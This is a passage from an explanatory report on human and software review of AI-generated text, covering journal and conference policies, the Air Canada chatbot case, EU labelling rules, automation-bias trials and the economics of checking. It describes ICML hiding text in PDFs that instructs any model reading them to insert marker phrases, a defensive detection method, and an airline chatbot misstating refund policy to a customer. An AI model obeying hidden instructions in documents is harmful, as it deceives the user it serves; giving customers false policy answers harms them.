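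arXiv has chosen a deterrent too. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. Such evidence includes invented references and leftover remarks from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers, according to CERN Courier (2026). Specialists in research integrity welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported.

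### Why reviewers have less freedom

Journals often let authors delegate more than reviewers can. Programming Journal's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* permits authors to write with a text generator if they disclose which tool they used, for what, and where in the paper. Reviewers must write their reviews themselves and may not upload a submission to any service that can't guarantee confidentiality. The difference makes sense because a journal asks for a review to get a particular expert's judgement, which even an accurate review by a model would not supply.

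The machine learning conference ICML offered its 2026 reviewers two sets of rules. One banned language models. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but ICML's *LLM Policy* barred reviewers from asking a model to assess a paper's quality, list its weaknesses or outline the review. ICML did not impose the ban on anyone who strongly preferred the permissive rules.

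The organizers then tested whether reviewers kept to the ban. In each paper's PDF, they hid text that a model would read but a person reading normally would not see. It instructed the model to include two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. If both phrases appeared in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the file to a model. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a model submitted 795 reviews that failed the test.

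That was about 1% of all reviews, but the total includes reviews written under the permissive rules, so the rate among people who had accepted the ban must have been higher. The trap was also easy to avoid, because it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period and mainly caught people who pasted in the file and copied out the result. These reviewers had the expertise to do the work, and each had made an explicit promise. Agarwal and colleagues don't say why they broke it, but reviewing is mostly unpaid, and lack of time is a plausible reason.

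ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers. Reviewers otherwise have little to lose from a careless review, so the risk of having a paper rejected ought to change their behaviour. The penalty also fell on co-authors who had broken no rule. Agarwal and colleagues did not judge the quality of the reviews, so the case is evidence that reviewers broke promises, not that their reviews contained errors.

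### An answer that nobody reviewed

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on text that no employee had seen. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, after a death in his family. According to its reply, he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

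Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by a chatbot. A British Columbia tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that a customer had no reason to check one part against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay the customer, Moffatt, about C$812, including interest and fees.

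A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts. The airline didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may not have used a language model, though the tribunal's reasoning would apply just as well to one that did.

The case settled who was responsible, but it gives airlines little incentive to prevent similar errors. Suppose a chatbot gives the same wrong answer to 1,000 customers, each of whom loses C$650, and ten of them keep a screenshot and bring a claim. The customers lose C$650,000 in total, and the airline pays about C$8,000, just over 1% of the loss.

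In October 2026, unionized staff at two Ohio newspapers, the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier, demanded that their employer take their bylines off stories that feature a chatbot, according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026). A reporter can reasonably decline to vouch for answers that a chatbot will give after her story appears, because she can't check them.

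### When European law lifts the label

Under Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, an organization that publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must label it. The label is not required if a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. This rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on the market.

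The European Commission (2026) explained in guidelines dated 20 July that public interest covers politics, public services, justice, health, consumer safety and many other subjects people might debate. For the rule to apply, the text must also reach a fairly large and open group of readers. The rule therefore does not cover a consultant's advice to a client, or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. It would presumably apply if a government later published the consultant's advice.

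Review means that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks the facts. It doesn't include a spell-check, a review by another AI system, a written editorial policy, or approval by an editor who hasn't engaged with the content. The organization should also publish the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, where readers can easily find them.

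Suppose a local newspaper uses a text generator to summarise its reporter's article about a town council decision. The summary needs a label on the newspaper's website unless, before publication, an editor checks it against the article and has the power to change or reject it. If software then uses AI to shorten the approved summary for the newspaper's app, and the change is substantive, the short version needs a label. The law firm Stephenson Harwood advises companies to review their contracts with agencies, journalists and distributors so that the duty to label falls on whoever makes such decisions.

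The Commission's definition deals well with reviewers who lack the knowledge to check a text or who merely click "approve", but less well with reviewers who lack time. The guidelines set no minimum effort or detection rate, so a hurried fact-check that misses half the errors could still qualify. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. However, they apply to missing labels, not false statements, so a publisher whose review is poor but still counts as genuine doesn't have to label the text and faces no fine under this article.

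The exemption gives publishers who dislike labels a reason to check generated text. But a reader who sees no label can't tell whether a person wrote the text, a person carefully reviewed it, or the publisher broke the law. Anyone affected can complain to the authorities, but the missing label isn't evidence of a violation, and an authority would have to find out what happened inside the newsroom.

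### Whether AI is like Excel

Quinn thinks a newspaper owes readers no special notice that it used AI. "I look at AI as a tool, like Microsoft Excel is a tool," he told CJR in February 2026, adding that his newspaper had never disclosed its use of Excel. An AI-drafted story at Cleveland.com carries only the reporter's byline unless she did very little of the work. Oremus and Nover (2026) report in *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* that notes at the bottom of the rewrite desk's stories told readers that AI tools had assisted and staff had reviewed the result.

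Comparing a model to a spreadsheet is right about responsibility, because a newspaper can't blame the spreadsheet for a wrong total or the model for a wrong quotation. A label disclosing that a model was used adds no information about a story's accuracy if staff have checked every statement, and it can't replace that check if they haven't.

Unlike a spreadsheet, which adds up the numbers a reporter gives it, a text generator can make up a quotation. It gets quotations wrong often enough that Cleveland.com's staff watch for such errors. A reader who knew how a story was written could treat its quotations more cautiously. That matters more if the checking is unreliable, and some of the newspaper's journalists think it is. One told Oremus and Nover that AI-generated stories had minimal guardrails despite claims of thorough editing, but Quinn disputed this. Readers may also care who wrote a story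 for reasons unrelated to accuracy, as they would with a ghostwritten memoir.

At the other extreme, the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli argues for what she calls a more radical transparency. Columbia Journalism Review's *How transparent should I be about AI?*, from July 2026, lists her uses of AI, down to asking ChatGPT for another word for "cringe". A more informative entry describes how Google's AI summary confirmed something she half-remembered about a journalist's home-made language model. When asked for a source, Gemini couldn't find one, and the claim was removed from the draft.

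A list that complete would be tedious under every news story, and the entries for synonyms would hide the one that matters. The Programming Journal asks authors to state which tool they used, for what task and where in the text, which seems a better model. A newspaper could also say who checked the result, but it would have to get that right, since a note about how a story was made is a factual claim like any other, as the false byline in Cleveland showed.

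### What labels do to trust

When Cleveland.com posted AI-generated videos without a label in April 2026, Mahadevan and Holan wrote that data from Poynter and the University of Minnesota had shown that disclosure was crucial to audience trust. Experiments, however, suggest that labelling a single article can reduce trust. For *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"* (2024), Benjamin Toff, then at Minnesota, and Felix Simon showed nearly 1,500 Americans real AI-generated news stories, with or without a label. People trusted the labelled news less, even though they did not rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. The drop was concentrated among those who trusted the news more to begin with, and it largely disappeared when the story also listed its sources.

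Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found a similar penalty for headlines in two experiments, also published in 2024, with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a model had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false", and it arose because people assumed that a model had written the entire headline without human supervision.

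The penalty also applies outside news. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which people judged teachers, job applicants, companies and others who did or did not admit to using AI. Admitting it reduced trust, but being exposed by someone else reduced trust more.

A newspaper that discloses its use of AI therefore loses some trust, and one that hides it loses more, but only if it is exposed. If exposure would lose twice as much trust as a label, hiding the use of AI loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. Newsrooms that rely on voluntary disclosure are asking staff to act against that incentive. However, these experiments measured first reactions, and Simon told Oremus and Nover that attitudes could change if people found value in articles made with AI.

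The European rule may also change what a label means. Publishers can leave the label off text they have reviewed, so labeled texts will increasingly be ones that nobody checked, and readers who assume a labeled text is unchecked will often be right. A newsroom that reviews its AI drafts and still labels them would then look more careless than it is. It could avoid this with a more specific note, for example that a model drafted the story from the reporter's interviews and she checked every quotation against her recordings.

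## How well people and software catch machine errors

A reporter's check of every quotation in an AI draft should reassure readers only if it would have caught most of the wrong ones. Nearly all policies on text generators rely on a human reviewer, but they rarely state what share of errors that person catches. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that human review depends on reviewers being effective and consistent, which they aren't always.

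### Automation bias, laziness and justified trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. Researchers studied it in pilots, doctors and soldiers long before chatbots existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to watch gives less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling.

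Automation bias differs from laziness, in which an editor knows that a draft needs checking but doesn't want to do it. An editor with automation bias may work hard all day and still pass a false figure, because she gives a figure from the machine less thought than she would give the same figure from a new intern.

Automation bias differs from justified trust. Suppose an editor has compared 500 AI transcripts with the recordings, found one trivial mistake, and now checks only the passages she quotes. If she misses an error, that doesn't prove she was biased, since checking everything may not have been worth the time. To identify automation bias, an experiment has to measure how people respond to correct output as well as to errors. Someone who rejects everything a machine produces will never accept an error, but will also get no benefit from its correct output.

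### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School, is an often-cited experiment on how the quality of AI affects people's effort. It used algorithms that predict a candidate's ability, not text generators. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour each, at their usual rate, to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview. The job required mathematics, and the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so each decision had a right answer. Accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

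Some recruiters worked without AI. The others got AI recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew how accurate their recommendations were. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged 32 without feedback.

Recruiters with the 75% system spent more time on each application than any other group and followed the recommendations less often than those with better systems. They also judged candidates better than recruiters with the 85% system did. This difference was clear on a ten-point scale that took account of the recruiters' confidence, but it could have been chance when Dell'Acqua scored decisions only as right or wrong. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

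Both imperfect AI systems improved the recruiters' accuracy on average compared with having no AI, and the perfect system improved it most. People sometimes exaggerate the study's findings about high-quality AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular book in which Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all".

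The experiment is good evidence that people put in less effort when they believe a system is better. It is weaker evidence of automation bias, because the recruiters knew how accurate their system was and had only a small bonus at stake. Some may have reasonably decided that another minute on an application wasn't worth it.

### Doctors given wrong advice

More recent trials have given doctors output that the researchers knew to be wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, were offered recommendations without errors. For the other half,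 the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

Graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given error-free ChatGPT recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half the cases in the flawed group contained errors, so if scores on the other cases were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors averaged about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was presumably larger among doctors who read a wrong recommendation.

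Part of the gap probably reflects a lack of correct advice rather than harm from wrong advice. A doctor who would have missed a diagnosis on her own and then reads a wrong recommendation lowers her group's score, even though the recommendation didn't cause her to miss it. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects. All the doctors in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, only that it didn't fully protect them from wrong recommendations.

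*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) could isolate the harm from AI advice because its pathologists recorded their own estimates before seeing the AI's. They estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells, and judged whether it was above 25%. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed their answer on whether it was above 25%, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good.

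The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560 assessments). The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the share of wrong advice that people accepted must have been higher than 7%. The denominator for measuring how well a review works should be the number of errors, but many published rates use the number of texts or cases.

### Wrong answers that look well sourced

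Many organizations want text generators to cite sources so that a reviewer can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors use such sources. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw an AI system's answer and the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it cited. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, even if they disagreed with it, and could then change their own answer.

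The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table covers the cases where the AI could have changed the outcome.

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

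Doctors nearly always resisted a wrong answer when they thought its sources were irrelevant. When a source seemed to support it, they resisted only about a third of the time, even though they had just given the right answer themselves.

It was sensible to pay attention to the sources, since the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most doctors thought a source supported its answer and on 66% of the others. But this habit, which works well on average, fails on the errors that are hardest to spot. A lawyer faces a similar problem when she reads a real case and finds a sentence that seems to help her client.

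Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing and unconvincing citations at random, so the table doesn't prove that the citations changed the doctors' minds. Doctors who already half believed the AI's answer may have been more likely to find its citations convincing. The bottom row is also based on only 48 decisions.

Doctors got more answers wrong by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. In 61 cases, a doctor who was wrong didn't adopt the AI's right answer, while in only 17 cases a doctor gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong. The published figures imply that the AI alone was right on about 87.5% of the 192 questions that three doctors each reviewed, so the doctors would probably have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

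*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomized trials from 2024 to 2026 in which doctors with access to a model did not reliably outperform the model alone. They would have outperformed it if they had corrected its errors and accepted everything else. But the trials used test questions that contained all the relevant facts, so they don't measure the advantage a doctor in a clinic gets from seeing, for example, that the patient is limping. A reporter who did the interviews for a story has the same kind of advantage over a model.

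### When errors are rare

Both the Pakistani trial and the recruiting experiment used AI that was often wrong. But when a text generator makes a serious mistake in only one document out of 100, a reviewer may read for days without finding one.

Psychologists call the tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools among other objects in pictures. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in 100 did, although the tools were no harder to see. People who seldom find a target stop looking sooner, since "nothing there" is nearly always right. They also want stronger evidence before they report one.

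Reading a draft for anything that looks wrong is much like that search. The reader decides how long to look and how odd a sentence must be before she investigates it, so she will probably catch a smaller share of errors when they are rare. Checking 12 figures against a budget is less like that search, because she finishes only when she has looked up all 12, and each figure either matches or doesn't. Even so, after matching 300 figures in a row, she may start to glance at them instead of reading them.

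Direct evidence on text is scarce. The nearest parallel is Lijo's experiment, in which an AI reviewer mostly stopped looking things up when told that errors were rare. However, the reviewer was following a price list, so this was not a lapse in attention.

One medical trial with infrequent errors is more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings of lung tissue, or 2.3%. By its strictest count, adopting a wrong prediction caused harm in 12 readings, which is 0.2% of all readings and 10% of those where the AI was wrong. Specialists can evidently resist most wrong predictions when these are uncommon. However, each pathologist was making a diagnosis with the AI's help, which demands more engagement than approving a finished report, and people in a trial may take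 more care than they would in routine work.

Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors in everyday work than in a trial full of planted errors. An organization that tests its reviewers for one afternoon, with a mistake in every second text, should expect them to do worse once mistakes are rare.

### What helps a reviewer

Forming a view before seeing the output doesn't fully protect people from machine errors. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* and the dermatologists in Chanda's study recorded their own answers first, and some still gave up correct ones. One of the trials in *AI Consilium* compared doctors who got the AI's opinion first with doctors who got it second. Both groups diagnosed better than doctors using conventional resources.

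Recording a first answer also shows where the AI changed somebody's mind, so a hospital could send only those cases to a second doctor. But the first doctor has to do the whole job before she sees the output, which removes most of the time the AI would save. For a summary, it takes less work to write down the five points it ought to contain before reading it. That should help most with omissions, which a reader is unlikely to notice if she relies on the summary to judge what was important.

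Putting the source next to each claim helps reviewers if they can compare the two, as with a quotation and a transcript. It is more useful than an AI-written explanation of why the claim is right. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. In another study, by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

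The evidence that checklists help catch errors comes partly from tests of software. AI judges found more omissions in clinical notes when Fox and colleagues gave them a list of facts to look for. In the experiment by Ki and colleagues, a table of questions and answers helped people judge translations they couldn't read. A checklist also makes it harder to stop checking early, but it won't help with errors nobody thought to include.

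Warnings can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI were given six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 points. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the light together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

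Airport screeners rarely see a weapon, so security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that it did so. This keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they find. A newsroom editor could do the same by altering a figure in an occasional AI summary and restoring it after the review.

Organizations can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones their reviewers miss. Suppose a newsroom plants 100 errors over a year and its reviewers find 70 of them, along with 14 real errors. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, the reviewers caught about 70% of the real errors too, so there were about 20 and about six were published. This estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. The newsroom also risks publishing a planted error if somebody forgets to remove it.

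More time seems to help reviewers, but perhaps less than one would expect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists switched from a right answer to a wrong one about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but when they switched under pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. In one of the trials reviewed in *AI Consilium*, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care than those without it, but also took longer. Extra time is most useful when the reviewer can check the text against something definite, such as a recording, and much less useful when she only rereads it.

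### What software can check

People find looking up citations tedious, but a program does it easily and checks the thousandth reference as thoroughly as the first. Citation checkers compare the title, authors or case number with a database and flag anything they can't match. They are well suited to catching the rare errors that people miss, but most confirm only that a source exists.

Software checkers also raise false alarms. Suppose a report has 1,000 references, five of which are invented, and a checker finds all five but also flags 2% of the genuine ones because of misspelled names or gaps in its database. It will flag about 25 references, and only one in five of those will be fake. Someone has to investigate all 25, and after a dozen false alarms, that person may accept the next flagged reference without checking it. The software reduces the number of references to investigate from 1,000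 to 25, but the result still depends on a person taking each flag seriously.

Checking whether a statement is true is much harder to automate. The editing assistant that Axios described to CJR suggests edits to grammar and style, but as a fact-checker it still missed some errors and flagged some correct statements. Even if it missed errors, editors could use it in addition to their own checks as long as it seldom raised false alarms. If it flagged too many correct statements, they would waste time on it and probably start ignoring it.

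An editor can accept or reject a suggested wording at a glance, but she has to go back to the source to check a factual query. So a tool with an error rate that would make it a nuisance for fact-checking can still be quite useful for style.

### Models that judge other models

Organizations increasingly have one model review another's work, mainly because it is cheap. RAND, an American research organization, built automated graders for language models' open-ended answers. The best grader did at least as well as a small pilot group of people without expertise in the subject, and cost several orders of magnitude less. Matching non-experts is a modest standard, but it is an improvement where nobody would otherwise read the answers.

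The main worry is that the reviewing model will make the same mistakes as the writing model. Suppose three models each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only one error in 1,000 will get past all three. If they all miss the same errors, 10% will still get through, and the second and third models add nothing. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they may well repeat the same misconception if it is common on the web. In Ahuja's study, a model got full marks because it had made the same mistake as the answer key.

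The traffic light in the trial of behavioral nudges came from three different families of model, which should reduce this problem. The trial can't show by how much, because the researchers planted the errors in the recommendations. Other models may be much better at noticing planted errors than errors they would have made too. A fairer test would use mistakes that ChatGPT made on its own.

A reviewing model is less likely to make the same errors as the model that wrote the text if it is given the source. A model that checks a politician's quotation from memory may rely on the same faulty association that produced the quotation. If it has the transcript, it can search for the words, and ordinary software can then confirm that they are there.

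### Judgements without a clear standard

Some work can't be checked against a source. For example, a newsroom choosing between two investigations has to use judgement, and the best available test of a model is whether it agrees with experienced people. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried this test with proposals for AI safety research.

Baig and colleagues had an AI model write 135 proposals and asked ten researchers to score them. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, one researcher's preferences matched another's 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Among judgements that researchers were strongly confident about after the discussion, agreement rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart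 on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would share that researcher's preference on these pairs 77% of the time.

The best model in August, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even that result was barely distinguishable from chance. The other models all scored within that range.

When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, a model's stated probability of preferring one of them could change by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, even though they were instructed not to. An editor who asks a model to choose between two drafts should at least ask again with the drafts reversed, and ignore the answer if it changes.

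The comparison may be somewhat unfair to both the people and the models. A reader who commented on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that the models had little room to reason and no web search. Fable 5 scored 48% on its lowest effort setting and did better with more effort. The answer key consists of researchers' opinions, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks for disagreeing with them.

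Models do much better when they can see from results that they are wrong. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models plan experiments on eight AI research problems, see the results and decide what to try next, with a numerical score for the outcome. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human experts' scores with less than half the computing power. Some newsroom decisions offer this kind of feedback and others don't. A model that suggests headlines can learn from how many people read each story to the end, but no similar measure shows whether a story about a councillor's private life was worth publishing.

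## Whether better models justify less oversight

The argument for relaxing oversight is that text generators make fewer mistakes than they used to, so organizations can check less of the output. This argument depends on five premises.

1. Error rates have fallen on the tasks the organization delegates.
2. The remaining errors are no worse than the old ones and no harder to spot.
3. Reviewers stay as careful as they were.
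4. The organization can find out the error rate without checking everything.
5. It doesn't start producing far more texts, or giving the model harder tasks.

None of these premises has to hold perfectly. If reviewers become slightly less careful while the error rate falls by 90%, readers still see fewer errors. Whether less oversight is justified depends on how far each premise fails and whether anyone would notice.

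### The case for checking less

Checks cost money even when they find nothing. Suppose an organization publishes 20,000 texts a year, and 0.1% of them contain an error. A check costs £20 per text and finds 80% of the errors, and each error found saves £950. Checking everything costs £400,000 and catches 16 errors, which saves £15,200. Unless an error could do far more than £950 of harm, the organization should spend the money on something else, such as a second reader for the few texts that accuse somebody of a crime.

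In the San Francisco study of discharge summaries, the doctors' own summaries averaged almost two errors each, and the model did worse. If a later model did better than the doctors, a hospital that sends out doctors' summaries without a second check would need a reason to check the model's. One reason is that a model can repeat the same mistake in thousands of records, while doctors mostly make different ones. That justifies checking a sample for repeated mistakes, but not rereading every summary.

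*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) criticises people who treat existing professions and processes as fixed and expect technology to fit around them. One example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. A newsroom that requires an hour's review of texts with almost no errors could likewise publish less and gain very little accuracy.

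### Error rates have fallen unevenly

Models have improved on most tasks that researchers have measured more than once. The share of answers with problems in the BBC's results fell by more than a quarter in six months, and GPT-5's professional work beat a human expert's about three times as often as GPT-4o's had. Only the BBC figure is an error rate, and both comparisons end in 2025.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known series of measurements that runs to late 2026. It tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this length had been doubling every four months, and that METR's November update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. But a model that can handle longer tasks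 doesn't necessarily make fewer mistakes in a one-page summary, and an organization with thousands of summaries needs to know whether it does.

Benchmarks can also overstate how well models handle everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's benchmark with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimate of the length of task the models could handle was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The tasks and methods differ, so the ratios are rough, but they are still a good reason not to apply a benchmark's error rate to office work.

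Accuracy per answer can also overstate how reliable a model is across many answers. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in families of four similar ones, and tested 18 models. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed consistently across a family. Most of that drop comes from requiring repeated success, since four independent tries at 97% would all succeed only about 89% of the time. By the same arithmetic, if a model gets each fact right 99.9% of the time, a report with 200 facts still has an 18% chance of containing an error.

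A bigger difficulty for the first premise is that progress has depended on the kind of task. Kapoor and colleagues see "a growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America gives a plausible cause: developers can train a model by trial and error more easily when software can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics, than when success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

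If that is right, error rates fall fastest on the tasks that are already easiest to check. An organization then saves less reviewing time than it hoped, because reviewers spend most of their time on other tasks. Defenders of relaxing oversight can fairly reply that offices delegate a lot of transcription and extraction, and that a model's failure to design a useful experiment is no evidence that it misreads invoices. Most of the results on research are also first measurements, so they are better evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. The first premise is therefore true for some tasks and unproven for others.

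### The errors that remain

Improving a model tends to remove the obvious errors first, because developers and users notice them. In court filings, for example, misreadings of real cases may be replacing citations of nonexistent ones. This change in the kind of error can greatly affect a reviewer.

Suppose an old model makes 400 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones in 10,000 texts. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. A new model makes 40 obvious errors and 80 subtle ones in the same number of texts.

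| | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, every text checked | 500 | 380 | 120 |
| New model, every text checked | 120 | 52 | 68 |
| New model, no check | 120 | 0 | 120 |

The new model makes 76% fewer errors, but only 43% fewer reach readers, because reviewers now catch 43% of errors instead of 76%, even though they are working just as hard. If a subtle error does five times as much harm as an obvious one, total harm falls by only 26%.

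The second premise fails badly in this example, yet the case for dropping the check is stronger than before. Checking costs £20 a text, so each error caught used to cost about £530 and now costs about £3,850. Without the check, the new model would publish as many errors as the old model did with it, 40 obvious and 80 subtle, and the organization would save £200,000. Alternatively, the organization could keep the check and publish fewer errors. It could also drop the general read-through and spend part of the saving on a check designed for subtle errors, such as comparing each quoted passage with the argument it is supposed to support.

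Some of the remaining errors are simple. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, several models gave the wrong answer when asked how many mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them. Anyone can catch that mistake by counting, but a reviewer who has watched the model solve difficult problems may not think to count. The example has limited relevance to text, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

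### When checking less is rational

Recruiters in the experiment described earlier put in less effort when they had better AI, and people searching pictures miss more targets when targets are rare. Both results could come from lapses. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang and colleagues describe a worker who never lapses but can still leave her employer worse off when the AI improves.

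The worker either does a task by hand or delegates it, and if she delegates, she decides how hard to check. The probability that the task ends well is

success = (1 − x) × p_w + x × [p_a + (1 − p_a) × d × p_w]

Here x is the probability that she delegates, p_w is her own success rate, p_a is the AI's success rate, and d is the share of the AI's errors that her check catches. The first term covers tasks she does by hand. The bracketed expression covers delegated tasks, which succeed if the AI is right, or if it is wrong and she notices, redoes the task and gets it right. If she is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, delegation gives better results than working by hand only if she catches more than 38% of the AI's errors.

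The worker chooses what is best for her, counting her effort. In the paper's illustrative figures, a right answer instead of a wrong one is worth 14 points to her and 26 to her employer, which bears only 30% of the burden of her effort. Suppose that doing the task by hand takes 1 point of effort, and that she can't spot the AI's errors at all. If the AI is right 65% of the time, delegating would save her that point but lower the chance of a right answer by 10 percentage points, a loss to her of 1.4 points, so she does the task by hand.

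Now the AI's success rate improves to 70%. She loses only 0.7 points in failures by delegating, so she delegates every task and checks none of them. The overall success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Her employer loses 1.3 points per task in failures and saves 0.3 in effort, so the better AI leaves it 1 point per task worse off.

The change is abrupt because a worker who gains anything by delegating one such task gains by delegating them all, so a tiny improvement in the AI can move her from doing every task by hand to doing none. A worker who already delegates and checks changes more gradually. By the same formulas, a fairly good checker catches 45% of errors when the AI is wrong 35% of the time and 27% when it is wrong 20% of the time. She stops checking once the AI's error rate drops below about 10%. The final error rate still falls, from 23% to 16% to about 10%, but her employer would much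 prefer that she keep checking.

The model doesn't support a general warning against better AI. In the example with the unskilled checker, the employer loses only when the AI's success rate is between about 68% and 74%, because in that range delegation benefits the checker but not the employer. This loss disappears where text generators already do better than the staff who use them, though the interests of staff and employers still differ over how much to check.

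Huang and colleagues show how to estimate these quantities from data on a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. A case counted as a success only if the clinician's answers matched the experts' on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 17 cases (44.7%) alone, the AI in 14 (36.8%), and the clinician with the AI's help in 15 (39.5%), in about a third less time. The researchers infer a detection rate of 9%, but this estimate depends on the one-case difference between the AI alone and the clinician with its help, and they present the exercise as an illustration, not a test.

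Their analysis suggests that if an employer can observe checking, rewarding it directly makes more workers check. A bonus for good results has mixed effects, since it can cost the employer more than it brings in. A newsroom can make checking visible with little extra work by having the reviewer record the page where she found each figure.

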